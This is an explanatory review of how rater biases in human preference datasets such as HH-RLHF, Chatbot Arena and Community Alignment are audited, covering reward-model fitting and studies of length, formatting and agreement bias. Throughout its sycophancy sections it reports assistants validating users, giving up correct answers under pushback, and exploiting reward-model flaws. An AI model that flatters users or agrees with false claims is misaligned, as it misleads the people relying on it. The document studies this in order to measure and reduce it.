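# Auditing human preference data and rater behaviour for biases that assistants learn

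## From human comparisons to a trained assistant

Preference data are records of which of two or more answers a person liked best. The companies behind AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude collect these records in large numbers and use them to train the assistant towards the kind of answer people chose, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A weakness of this method is that the assistant learns whatever the choices reward. If raters, the people who do the choosing, favour answers that agree with them, run long, use bullet points or sound confident, training can teach the assistant those biases along with the helpfulness the developer wanted. An audit of preference data looks for such biases in the records and in the raters' behaviour, and tries to estimate how much of the remainder is error or honest disagreement.

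An assistant starts out as a base model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example using the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a deadline in a gambling law. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through RLHF and other later training, gave one sentence naming Bush and another with his dates in office. Some of that difference comes from instruction tuning, a stage before RLHF in which the model learns the question-and-answer format by imitating example conversations.

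### Collecting a comparison

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, gave a detailed early account of the procedure in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Paid crowdworkers typed requests into a chat window. The model returned two answers to each request, and the worker marked which was better and how strongly they preferred it. The chosen answer stayed in the conversation and the worker wrote the next message, with about four comparisons per conversation. The team discarded pairs where the worker had expressed only the weakest preference and counted all the others equally. The training run therefore received one bit per pair, which recorded the answer the worker preferred but not the reasons.

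People find it easier to compare two drafts than to write an ideal answer from scratch, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book. Comparisons also avoid the problem of one person's seven out of ten being another's five. The website described in *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) has volunteers vote between answers because it is hard to hold many different users to one grading rubric.

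### Fitting the reward model

Nobody can ask a rater about every answer an assistant produces in training, so a second model stands in for the rater. This reward model is usually a language model whose final layer the developer has replaced with one that outputs a single number, the score r. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

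With equal scores the predicted chance is 50%. A gap of 1 in A's favour gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. Suppose answer A currently scores 1 point higher than answer B, which means the model gives A a 73% chance of being picked. Each time a rater picks A, fitting widens the gap by an amount proportional to 0.27, the probability the model gave B, and each time a rater picks B, it narrows the gap in proportion to 0.73. These adjustments cancel out when raters pick A 73 times in 100, so the gap reflects how often raters choose one kind of answer over another. Adding ten to every score would change no predictions, so a high score does not mean an answer is good in any absolute sense.

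Liu and colleagues work through a simple version in which the score is a weighted sum of the answer's features. Fitting it is then logistic regression on the feature differences between the chosen and rejected answers. A feature that chosen answers tend to have more of gets a positive weight, other features held equal, and a feature that never differs within a pair drops out. In their running example, from the public ratings dataset PRISM, a participant asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 said it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update and advised checking recent sources. The participant preferred GPT-4's answer, which was correct and also longer and more cautious. The label counts in favour of all three traits, and finding out which of them mattered requires many other pairs in which the traits vary separately.

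A well-fitted reward model predicts which responses raters will prefer, not how good those responses are. Bai and colleagues checked theirs on held-out helpfulness comparisons and found that the differences in score closely matched how often raters preferred one response to the other. The match would have been just as close if the raters had shared a bias.

### Optimising the assistant against the score

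The assistant now writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the assistant's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Then the loop repeats. Left to itself it will drift towards answers that exploit flaws in the reward model, so developers subtract a penalty for moving too far. The quantity to maximise, averaged over prompts, is

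average of r(x, y) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, π is the assistant's current distribution over answers, and π_ref is the base policy, the distribution it had before this stage. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far π has moved from π_ref. The developer sets τ, and a large value keeps the assistant near its old behaviour, while a small one lets its behaviour change more to raise the score.

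Direct preference optimisation skips the separate reward model and trains the assistant on the labelled pairs themselves. Best-of-N sampling skips training the assistant and instead draws N answers from it, keeping the one that the reward model scores highest. Bai and colleagues gathered part of their data this way, mostly with N = 16. All of these methods depend on the same labels, and optimisation can turn a small bias in the labels into a larger one in the assistant.

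The stages also feed back into each other. For about five weeks, Bai's team retrained its models roughly weekly on fresh comparisons and gave the new models to the crowdworkers, who were then choosing among answers that their own earlier choices had shaped.

### Prompts, answers and labels

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, write the making of a preference dataset as a product of three probabilities:

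Pr(prompt) × Pr(answers | prompt) × Pr(label | answers, prompt)

A person writes a prompt, a person or a model supplies candidate answers, and a rater picks one. Bias can enter at any of these steps, including the first two, before the rater has judged anything.

Prompts first. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, built a dataset named Community Alignment, and for part of it had a Llama model write the opening prompts, with an instruction to avoid physical and mental health, politics and misinformation, among other subjects. Suppose that people want blunt correction about medicines and gentle encouragement about holiday plans. Comparisons on those prompts would capture the taste for encouragement and miss the taste for correction, and a reward model trained on them would have to guess at the sickbed from the beach. (Raters also wrote prompts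 of their own, with an invitation to bring up religion or politics, which fills some of the gap.)

A harder limit is that raters can choose only from the answers they are shown. Zhang and colleagues imagine a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model never writes the religious reply, no rater can choose it, and the dataset will show no demand for it. When they drew four answers from a model by ordinary sampling, only 15% of the sets, averaged over 21 models, contained an answer leaning towards traditional values. When they asked a model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60%. They then trained models towards particular values on both kinds of data. Models trained on the ordinary samples beat the originals at rates close to chance, while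 those trained on the deliberately varied answers did so around 70–90% of the time. An AI judge labelled every dataset by the same standard, so the improvement came from the choice of answers, not from better raters.

Movva and colleagues distinguish between a dataset's measurable preferences, which are the traits that differ between the answers in a pair, and its expressed preferences, which are the measurable traits that predict the label. If an audit finds no preference for a trait, the answers in each pair may never have differed in that trait.

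Anthropic's own data contain an example of bias in the labels themselves. The crowdworkers had instructions to reward honesty. The longer version warned them that the assistant had no internet access and often fabricated websites, and that they should view any link "with great suspicion". Workers could have checked a link with one click, but Bai and colleagues report that they often preferred answers containing web addresses that did not work.

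### The main public datasets

Most of the evidence about raters comes from a handful of open collections, which differ at every one of these steps.

| Dataset | Who writes the prompts | Where the answers come from | How the label arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | Two answers from Anthropic's models | The same worker picks one |
| Chatbot Arena (LMArena) | Visitors to the site | Two anonymous models | The same visitor votes |
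| PRISM | Recruited participants | Up to four of 21 models at the first turn | The same participant scores each on a slider |
| Community Alignment | Researchers for some opening prompts, raters for the rest | Four answers from one Llama model | A rater picks one of four |
| Stanford Human Preferences | Reddit users | Reddit users | Other users' votes on comments |

HH-RLHF, the dataset from Anthropic's 2022 paper, has about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. In the helpfulness task, workers wrote their own requests and chose the "more helpful and honest" answer. The guidance told them to want the kind of help a friend or subject expert would give. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the more harmful answer, so anyone training on those comparisons has to flip the labels. At one point, roughly 20 prolific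 workers accounted for about 80% of the data, so it may not represent the preferences of people in general.

Chatbot Arena, by contrast, collects votes from a large crowd that receives hardly any instructions. A visitor types anything, reads two answers labelled A and B, and may keep chatting before voting. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the four buttons are A, B, tie and both bad, and the models' names appear only after the vote, so reputation cannot sway it. The site opened in the spring of 2023 and by January 2024 had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users, with 77% of the conversations in English. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports a later total of over 3 million votes. The operators also fit the Bradley–Terry formula to these votes, but with one score for each model instead of one for each answer, and publish the result as a leaderboard.

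*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of 1,500 participants born in 75 countries. The researchers asked each participant to have six conversations with language models: two about anything, two touching on the participant's values, and two on something controversial where they live. Participants rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", without guidance on what makes an answer good. The software recorded each rating as a number from 1 to 100, which participants could not see. Ranking answers by these scores turns the ratings into comparisons. The researchers also told the models to stay within 50 words so that length would not sway the scores, which makes PRISM poorly suited to studying whether raters prefer long answers.

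Community Alignment is the largest of the deliberately international datasets, with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Its unusually explicit instructions, under the heading "Personal Opinion Only", tell raters to ignore what the company or anyone else might value. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so disagreement can be examined directly, unlike in HH-RLHF and PRISM, which have one rater per prompt. Zhang and colleagues screened for inattention with trick items, such as a request for a school science essay where three of the four replies concern a cruise, a recipe and a joke. They removed more than 350 raters who failed repeated quality checks.

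Stanford Human Preferences uses Reddit readers' votes on comments as its preference labels, rather than judgments from ordinary raters. Nobody asked those readers which comment was more helpful, and they may upvote a joke as readily as good advice.

UltraFeedback often appears alongside these collections, but an AI model produced its labels. Lambert calls it the first prominent synthetic preference dataset. If its labels favour long answers, that reflects the model's preference and isn't direct evidence about human raters, even if the model learned the preference from people.

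In HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and PRISM, the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Lambert credits the researcher John Schulman with the open question of whether different people should do these tasks to avoid sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear when they should be corrected. Someone who has just typed out an opinion is likely to be less neutral than another rater about a reply that disputes it. But the roles are hard to separate in a live conversation, which can hardly continue unless the person having it chooses between the answers.

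### What counts as a bias

A bias is a consistent difference between what the data measure and what their collector meant them to measure. Random label noise is not a bias because it favours no particular trait. This definition only works if the collector's aim is stated, and often it isn't.

Sometimes researchers deliberately leave raters to choose their own criteria. Bai and colleagues write that they did not aim to define "helpful" and "harmless" and mostly let workers interpret the words "as they see fit". Kirk and colleagues withheld guidelines because they wanted to observe differences in values, which a rubric would have suppressed. Chatbot Arena asks visitors only which answer they prefer.

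Suppose a rater prefers an answer that flatters her politics to one that corrects a factual slip. Her choice is exactly what Community Alignment's instructions ask for, so the label is faithful. Under Anthropic's instructions, which put honesty beside helpfulness, it is probably a mistake. Chatbot Arena supplies no standard for deciding whether she chose correctly. An auditor who calls her vote there biased is applying an outside standard, perhaps accuracy or what she would want on reflection, and the finding is only as sound as the argument for that standard.

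Commercial developers and their data suppliers agree on what raters should reward, in documents that Lambert describes as intricate and full of corner cases and priorities. OpenAI released the instructions for InstructGPT, its 2022 model, but industrial RLHF is mostly closed, so outsiders have little means of checking whether a model's behaviour matches what its raters were told to reward. Lambert also leaves open whether professional raters follow such instructions or fall back on their own values.

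### How far developers still rely on human comparisons

Assistant training relies less exclusively on human comparisons than it did in 2022, though it is hard to tell from outside how much less. In the September 2026 version of his book, Lambert treats RLHF as one component of a longer process. Another is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the output, for instance by comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution. He places most of the current innovation there. AI judges have also taken over some of the comparison work, because models of GPT-4's class became reliable enough to do it and are far cheaper than people. Academic studies find that preference labels from AI perform about as well in training as human ones.

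Lambert reports that frontier laboratories still treat human preference data as a "competitive moat", and that professional workforces produce the datasets behind the most popular models. He gives an example of a smaller contract worth about $500,000, with data delivered in weekly batches. His view is informed by training open models at Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI, but the companies he describes seldom publish what they buy. His account supports the claim that human comparisons still matter to leading assistants, though it doesn't show what fraction of any one assistant's training depends on them.

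Rater biases seem likely to matter most where a program can't check the answer. A program can check a sum, or whether every sentence of a poem starts with the letter g, but not whether advice to a grieving person was too soft or whether a reply should have contested the user's premise. Lambert describes preference training as largely concerned with style and with tastes that are hard to quantify, and those are the judgements that a leaning towards agreement, length or a confident tone would affect.

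## Do raters prefer answers that agree with the user?

In most of the preference datasets that researchers have checked, raters choose the more agreeable answer slightly more often than the less agreeable one. The meaning of this preference is open to dispute, because agreeing with a user is sycophantic only when the user needed correcting, and is otherwise helpful. Three teams have looked for the preference in existing labels, and each used an LLM judge, a language model that reads the answers and marks which ones agree with the user.

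### The first audit

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, first tested five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The assistants gave more positive feedback on an argument when the user claimed to like it, and often abandoned correct answers when the user expressed doubt. Developers had trained all five using human feedback, so the team looked for a cause in the preference labels.

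They took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. Claude 2 helped them draw up a list of traits, and GPT-4 then compared the two answers in every pair, trait by trait: which was more truthful, which was friendlier, more concise, more assertive and so on, with the option of calling them equal. (The main text counts 23 traits and the appendix lists 24 questions.) Each comparison became a row of numbers φ, with +1 where answer A had more of a trait, −1 where B did, and 0 where GPT-4 saw no difference. The team predicted the human choice from these numbers with a logistic regression:

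P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + αₙφₙ)

This is again the weighted-sum form of the Bradley–Terry model, and the aim of the audit is to estimate the weights α. The Bayesian regression started each weight from a prior assumption (a Laplace distribution centred on zero with a scale of 0.01) and then adjusted it using the data. A prior this narrow keeps each weight close to zero unless many comparisons provide evidence of an effect, so it tends to understate effects a little.

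The regression correctly predicted the rater's choice in 71.3% of held-out comparisons. Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter reward model, trained on the same dataset, was about 72% accurate. Two dozen traits with plain English names therefore predicted the labels almost as well as a very large network, although the network may not have relied on the same traits.

When the other measured traits were equal, even the most influential trait changed an answer's chance of being chosen by only about 6 percentage points. A 56% chance corresponds to a logistic weight of about 0.24, so an answer that led on two traits of that strength would have a 62% chance, and one that led on five would have a 77% chance. The regression was accurate because many small preferences added up.

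Matching the user's "beliefs, biases, and preferences" was one of the strongest predictors of which answer raters preferred. GPT-4 had assessed this trait with two questions, one about views the user stated and one about views the user implied. An answer that matches the stated views usually matches the implied ones too, and when two traits are correlated like this, a regression can shift weight from one to the other and fit the data almost as well. Sharma and colleagues saw signs of this in the estimates (the two weights had a correlation of about −0.3, the strongest of any pair), so they reported only the combined effect. This was a reasonable fix, but it meant that the ranking compared the effect of two questions for this trait with the effect of one question for every other trait.

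The team refitted the regression six times, leaving out a different sixth of the data each time, and then refitted it with individual traits removed. Agreement with the user stayed near the top of the ranking throughout, but an authoritative, assertive tone overtook it in some of these runs.

Truthfulness also raised an answer's chances of being preferred. When a user holds a false belief, an answer can't both agree with it and be truthful about it. The formula adds the weights of the two traits, so it predicts that the rater will choose the answer whose trait has the larger weight. It has no term for the combination of agreement and a false belief, so the weight on agreement is an average over users who were right, wrong or expressing a taste.

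The measure of agreement was also broad, because GPT-4 had to say which answer agreed better with the "preferences, biases, and beliefs explicitly stated by the human". A meatless recipe would count as agreeing with a user who asked for a vegetarian one. Part of the effect that the regression attributes to agreement may therefore come from raters rewarding an assistant for doing as they asked. The result supports the claim that raters like answers that fit what the user thinks and wants, which is weaker than the claim that they like flattery. In addition to this analysis, Sharma and colleagues tested crowdworkers directly and optimised answers against a reward model.

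### Reassurance and tact in personal advice

People who ask for advice often make no claim that anyone could look up. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposed a broader measure for these cases, based on the sociologist Erving Goffman's concept of face, the image of themselves that people want others to accept. An answer can protect the user's face by affirming them or by not challenging them. The paper's set of measures, ELEPHANT, uses GPT-4o to mark whether an answer does either.

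Researchers collected 1,404 requests for personal advice from three datasets and compared the preferred and dispreferred answers on four behaviours. Preferred answers more often contained emotional validation, such as telling users that their feelings were understandable, and indirect language, such as a hedged suggestion in place of an instruction. The researchers detected no difference in the other two behaviours. One was indirect action, which means confining the advice to coping and reflection when the user may need to change something. The other was accepting the user's framing, as when someone who has nearly been hit by a car asks how to become more fearless and gets tips on fearlessness.

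The labels favoured the two behaviours that concern how an answer is phrased, but not the two that concern the content of the advice. On this evidence, raters reward warmth and tact, but there is no sign that they reward an assistant for leaving a doubtful premise unchallenged.

The conference version published the following year, *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), drops indirect action and has slightly more advice requests (1,445). It also adds 10,000 pairs drawn at random from HH-RLHF.

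| Behaviour | Advice requests: preferred answers | Advice requests: dispreferred answers | HH-RLHF: preferred answers | HH-RLHF: dispreferred answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional validation | 38% | 33% | 5% | 4% |
| Indirect language | 58% | 54% | 47% | 41% |
| Accepting the framing | 18% | 19% | 55% | 55% |

The differences are statistically significant in the first two rows but not in the third. All of them are small compared with the gap between assistants and people that Cheng and colleagues report elsewhere in the same work. On open-ended requests for advice, the models validated the user in 72% of answers, compared with 22% for human advisers. A 5-point lean in the labels could explain a 50-point gap in behaviour only if training greatly enlarged it or something else contributed.

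Not all of these labels come from people. In the 2025 version, 946 of the 1,404 requests came from PRISM, where participants scored the answers themselves. Another 99 came from UltraFeedback, whose labels an AI model produced, and the remaining 359 came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of chatbot conversations. For PRISM and UltraFeedback, Cheng and colleagues took the highest-scoring answer as preferred and the lowest-scoring as dispreferred, but they give no rule for LMSYS-Chat-1M. About two-thirds of the original advice sample therefore clearly reflects human judgement. The HH-RLHF pairs are a useful addition because crowdworkers chose between those answers, and the same two behaviours came out ahead.

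The best and worst of up to four answers are likely to differ in many ways at once. Sharma's regression tried to hold such differences fixed, but this comparison does not. If better answers also tend to be kinder, raters will appear to prefer kindness even if nobody was choosing on that basis.

The rewarded behaviour can be harmless, as one of the team's examples shows. A user writes that they really hate the winter and asks how to get through it. Every answer suggests spending time with other people, among other tips, but only the preferred one opens by acknowledging that the user hates winter. That choice counts towards a preference for emotional validation, even though the user has said nothing that needs correcting.

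### Asking whether the user was right

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, Meta, October 2026) includes the soundness of the user's claim in its measurement. It uses "sycophancy" only for inappropriate agreement, meaning endorsement of a claim, preference or self-assessment when the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance.

The grader is an LLM judge, by default Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. In the first of two stages, it gives each claim in the user's message one of seven validity labels.

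| Validity label | Example or meaning |
|---|---|
| Valid | The Earth orbits the Sun |
| Partially valid | Cutting out all carbohydrates is the healthiest diet |
| Invalid | The Great Wall of China is visible from space |
| Unsupported | Turmeric cures arthritis |
| Contested | Remote work is more productive |
| Religious or value-based | A claim of faith or morals that evidence cannot settle |
| Unverifiable | The user's boss yelled at them today |

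It then rates the assistant's response to the claim on an agreeability scale: strong challenge (0), soft challenge (1), clarifying questions (2), neutral (3), omission of a relevant concern (4), implicit validation (5) and explicit validation (6). Fixed rules use the validity label and the response type to determine whether the agreement was inappropriate. The opposite mistake, challenging a user who was right, is a separate category.

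Suppose a user writes that the Earth orbits the Sun and asks whether that is correct. One answer confirms it and adds that an orbit takes a year. This is explicit validation and scores 6. Another answer asks what the user has been reading and scores 2. A rater who picks the first has preferred the more agreeable answer, and the agreement was warranted because the user was right.

In one example that Bhattacharjee and colleagues used to test the grader, a user has read that vaccines cause autism and asks for the mechanism. One reply mentions various theories and describes the science as complex and still debated. The team classes this as implicit agreement because the reply treats a settled question as open, even though it never endorses the claim. The other reply is a strong challenge, explaining that scientists firmly reject the link and that the original study was retracted for fraud. A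 rater who picks the first reply has again preferred the more agreeable answer, and this time the grader should flag it.

Many real messages fall between the two. In another of the team's examples, a landlord ignored black mould for six months, the user's daughter became ill, and the user plans to open several accounts and wreck the landlord's ratings with fake reviews. The assistant should sympathise with the family without helping with the reviews. When a message contains more than one claim, the grader judges the whole answer by its most serious failure.

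The main measure leaves validity out and compares only the scores on the agreeability scale:

margin = P(preferred answer scores higher) − P(preferred answer scores lower)

The solar system comparison and the vaccine comparison would each add the same amount to the margin. Telling them apart requires a separate margin for each kind of claim. The margin also doesn't reflect how far apart the two scores are, so choosing a 6 over a 5 counts as much as choosing a 6 over a 0.

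### What the labels show

The team sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three human datasets and kept those in which the user had made at least one claim. For Community Alignment, they paired the chosen answer with each of the three rejected answers. The last column of the table below is calculated from the figures before it and shows how often the rater chose the more agreeable answer, excluding ties.

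| Dataset | Pairs | Preferred answer more agreeable | Tied | Preferred answer less agreeable | Margin (points) | More agreeable answer wins, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 18,060 | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 12,759 | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 32,891 | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

Ties were the most common outcome in every dataset, so a margin can be small either because raters don't care about agreement or because the two answers seldom differ in it. One Llama model wrote all four answers to each Community Alignment prompt, which may explain why 70% of the pairs tied. But ties can't fully explain the small margin there, because raters hardly favoured the more agreeable answer even when the answers differed. In HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, raters favoured the more agreeable answer at about the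 same rate when there was a difference, so the gap between those two datasets' margins comes from the ties.

The 59% figure for HH-RLHF is reasonably consistent with the earlier regression on the same dataset. Sharma and colleagues found that, with other traits held equal, no trait raised an answer's chance of being preferred much above 56%. The 59% is not adjusted for other traits, so it also includes the effect of any other traits that raters like in agreeable answers.

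Bhattacharjee and colleagues also report that in Community Alignment the chosen answer was the single most agreeable of the four only 5.3% of the time. This is weak evidence against a preference for flattery, because so many answers tied that few sets of four can have had a single most agreeable one.

The margins look different once the claims are sorted by validity and subject. These are the combinations that the team present in the main text, out of 35 possible ones, in percentage points:

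| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Unsupported, about the user's own character | too few | too few | −7.7 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
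| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |

The authors conclude that the preference for validation is weak and concentrated where agreement is often appropriate. That describes HH-RLHF fairly well, where the margin is around 15 points when the user is right and 3 when the user makes an invalid moral claim. It describes Chatbot Arena less well, because the two largest Arena margins in the table are for invalid and contested moral claims rather than valid ones. However, when the team applied the stricter yes-or-no flag to all the claims together, preferred answers were only slightly more likely than rejected ones to contain inappropriate agreement in Arena and HH-RLHF, and about equally likely in Community Alignment.

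Raters favoured validation more when the user seemed closed to disagreement, for instance because they were defensive or treated the matter as settled. Between low-stakes and high-stakes claims, the margin in favour of validation rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena, fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF, and stayed near zero in Community Alignment. The Arena figures are the most worrying because they suggest that visitors favour agreement most where a mistake could do the most harm, but the figures don't separate users who were right from users who were wrong.

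### Why Community Alignment differs

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the collection procedure puts raters in different roles. An Arena visitor picks whatever they personally like, while a Community Alignment rater may judge in a "more explicitly value-sensitive frame". This explanation does not fit well with Community Alignment's "Personal Opinion Only" instructions. The margin could also be lower because the raters came from five countries, because a single model wrote the answers, or because some prompts excluded certain subjects. The study cannot separate these explanations.

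Three of the study's authors, Yasha Sheynin, Smitha Milli and Maximilian Nickel, also co-authored Community Alignment, the dataset that comes out best. One of the remedies they propose, combining representative pools of raters with sampling for diversity, closely resembles how they built that dataset. This overlap is a reason to want an independent replication, but not to dismiss the result. With two further graders, the margins had the same direction and Community Alignment still ranked lowest, and the team has released its code.

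### Errors by the LLM judge

Every figure so far depends on a language model's labels for the answers. Sharma and colleagues checked some of GPT-4's labels by hand and thought them good, but didn't publish an error rate. They got similar results with Claude 2 as the judge, and argued that occasional errors matter little in a large dataset. That is true of random errors, which mostly make an effect harder to detect, but not of systematic ones. If GPT-4 tends to mislabel confident answers as truthful, it will do so across all 15,000 pairs, and collecting more pairs won't correct the bias.

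The later teams checked their automated judges against human labels. Three annotators labelled 150 examples of each ELEPHANT behaviour, and GPT-4o matched their majority verdict at least 83% of the time. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had three of the authors label 299 answers, and their judge agreed with the majority on 275, or 92%. It caught all 131 answers that the majority had labelled as inappropriate agreement, but wrongly flagged 24 of the other 168.

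Such a grader overstates how common inappropriate agreement is, but has a milder effect on comparisons. If its errors fall equally on preferred and rejected answers, then

measured difference = true difference × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of inappropriately agreeing answers that the judge flags, here 100%, and specificity is the share of other answers that it correctly doesn't flag, here 86%. The measured difference is the true difference multiplied by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so a true difference of 10 points in the rate of inappropriate agreement would be measured as 8.6. If an ELEPHANT judge were right 83% of the time on both kinds of answer, the factor would be 0.66, and the measured 5-point difference in emotional validation would mean a true difference of about 7.6 points. Such errors make the preference for agreement look smaller than it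 is.

The judge's errors become a problem if they are unevenly distributed. Suppose the judge tends to read a courteous correction as agreement, and raters like courtesy. The labels would then appear to favour agreement even if every rater had been choosing courtesy. Neither validation exercise was designed to detect this.

The 92% from the check on Bhattacharjee's grader is also weaker support for the margins than it appears, because the check tested the yes-or-no flag, whereas the margins depend on the seven-step scale. In a second test on 99 examples, the grader's mistakes were mostly between neighbouring steps, such as implicit and explicit validation, and one such mistake is enough to turn a tie into a win or a loss. The human standard was not entirely independent either, because the three authors discussed their conflicting cases before settling their labels. They still disagreed on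 28 answers, and the grader's label matched the majority's on 22 of those. Some of the counted errors reflect how hard it is to distinguish kindness from sycophancy.

Another weakness is that, in the preference data, the grader itself decides whether the user's claim is valid. If it shares the user's misconception, it will label the claim valid and count a flattering answer as warranted agreement. Such mistakes would make raters look more discerning than they are. The paper acknowledges that a judge may share other models' failures to recognise factual errors.

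### Flattery, or warranted agreement that spreads

If raters reward flattery, they should favour agreement even when the user is wrong. When the user makes an invalid moral claim, raters clearly seem to do this in Chatbot Arena, but the margin is only +3.4 points in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The team says only that each of these cells has at least 100 comparisons. With 100 comparisons, half of them tied, the 95% margin of error would be about ±13 points. The Arena margin would exceed that, but the true margins in the other two datasets could easily be zero.

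Even the Arena result has other possible explanations. The two answers being compared usually come from different models, and the analysis doesn't control for their other traits. A model that disputes someone's account of a family quarrel may also lecture them or refuse to help, and a visitor who votes against it may be objecting to that instead. Sharma's regression controlled for other traits but could not separate true beliefs from false ones, which Bhattacharjee's analysis does without those controls. An audit that did both would test for flattery better than either.

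The other reading is that raters sensibly prefer answers that agree with users who are right, but the reward model learns to favour agreement even when the user is wrong. This could produce a sycophantic assistant. The evidence that raters have this preference is strong in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and weaker in Community Alignment.

A made-up example shows how this could happen. Take all the pairs in which one answer agrees with the user and the other does not. In 80% of them the user is right, and raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time. In the other 20% the user is wrong, and raters choose it only 45% of the time, so on balance they prefer the correction. A reward model that can't tell the two situations apart will fit the average:

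0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 45% = 57%

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this becomes a bonus of about 0.28 points for agreement, which the reward model adds whether or not the user is right. The model would then favour agreement with mistaken users, even though the raters who supplied the labels did not want this. A reward model that could recognise false claims might learn both preferences correctly from the same data.

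Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that such overgeneralisation is possible but did not train a model on the labels to test it. In other experiments, they found that the instructions given to AI judges and the profiles that assistants keep of their users can push towards agreement, so human labels may not be the only source of this pressure.

They recommend that developers check preference data by type of claim and reweight it before training, so that the reward model does not favour agreement where correction is needed. In the made-up example, the bonus for agreement would disappear only once mistaken users accounted for two-thirds of the weight. The reward model would then give no bonus for agreeing with any user, including those who were right. Reweighting can change the average reward for agreement, but to reward agreement only when it is deserved, the reward model must also be able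 to detect when the user is wrong.

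## Length, formatting and confident tone in existing labels

A short program can count words, bullet points and emojis, but deciding whether an answer agrees with the user takes a person or a language model. The evidence on length and formatting is therefore older and more plentiful than the evidence on agreement, and mistakes by an LLM judge rarely affect it. It is no easier to interpret, though, because a longer answer often contains more of what the user wanted.

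### How often the longer answer wins

The simplest audit for length bias is to count how often the preferred answer is the longer one. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports this figure for three datasets. In WebGPT, which contains long answers to open-ended questions, the longer answer was preferred 55.7% of the time. The figure was 59.6% for pairs of technical answers from Stack Exchange, where the answer with more upvotes counts as preferred, and 63.1% for RLCD, a synthetic dataset with no human labels. The preference for longer answers was weakest in WebGPT, the only one of the three in which raters compared two answers side by side.

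A reward model trained on the WebGPT labels predicted 61.5% of the choices in a test set. A rule based only on length beat chance by about half as much as the reward model, which had the text of the answers as input.

Chatbot Arena votes also tend to go to longer answers. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) examined 49,865 of these votes and found that the preferred answers averaged 192 words, compared with 160 for the unpreferred ones.

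Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) gives newer figures. Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, runs a chat application that occasionally shows a user two answers, one from the model they have been talking to and one from another model. When the left-hand answer was 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) shorter than the other, it won 20% of the time. When it was 2,000 tokens longer, it won 67%. Users can also vote "both good" or "both bad". If they treat left and right alike, about 13% of these votes were ties, and the longer answer won 77% of the rest.

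That looks like a far stronger preference than in WebGPT, but the length differences are also far larger. WebGPT answers average 169 tokens, while a gap of 2,000 can separate a paragraph from an essay. For more ordinary differences, *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) again reports a "consistent but modest" bias towards length in human preferences. It also reports that chosen and rejected answers used polite phrases almost equally often.

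### Bold text, lists and emojis

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues also compared the formatting of preferred and unpreferred answers in the Arena votes. Preferred answers more often contained bold text, lists and exclamation marks (18.5% had an exclamation mark, against 15.8% of unpreferred answers). Voters showed no preference for emojis or links.

As a judge, GPT-4 favoured answers with emojis and links, and it generally favoured the other traits more strongly than people did. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, which GPT-4 scores, preferred answers were on average 36% longer than unpreferred ones, compared with 20% in the Arena votes. The two sets of answers came from different models and prompts, which may explain some of the gap.

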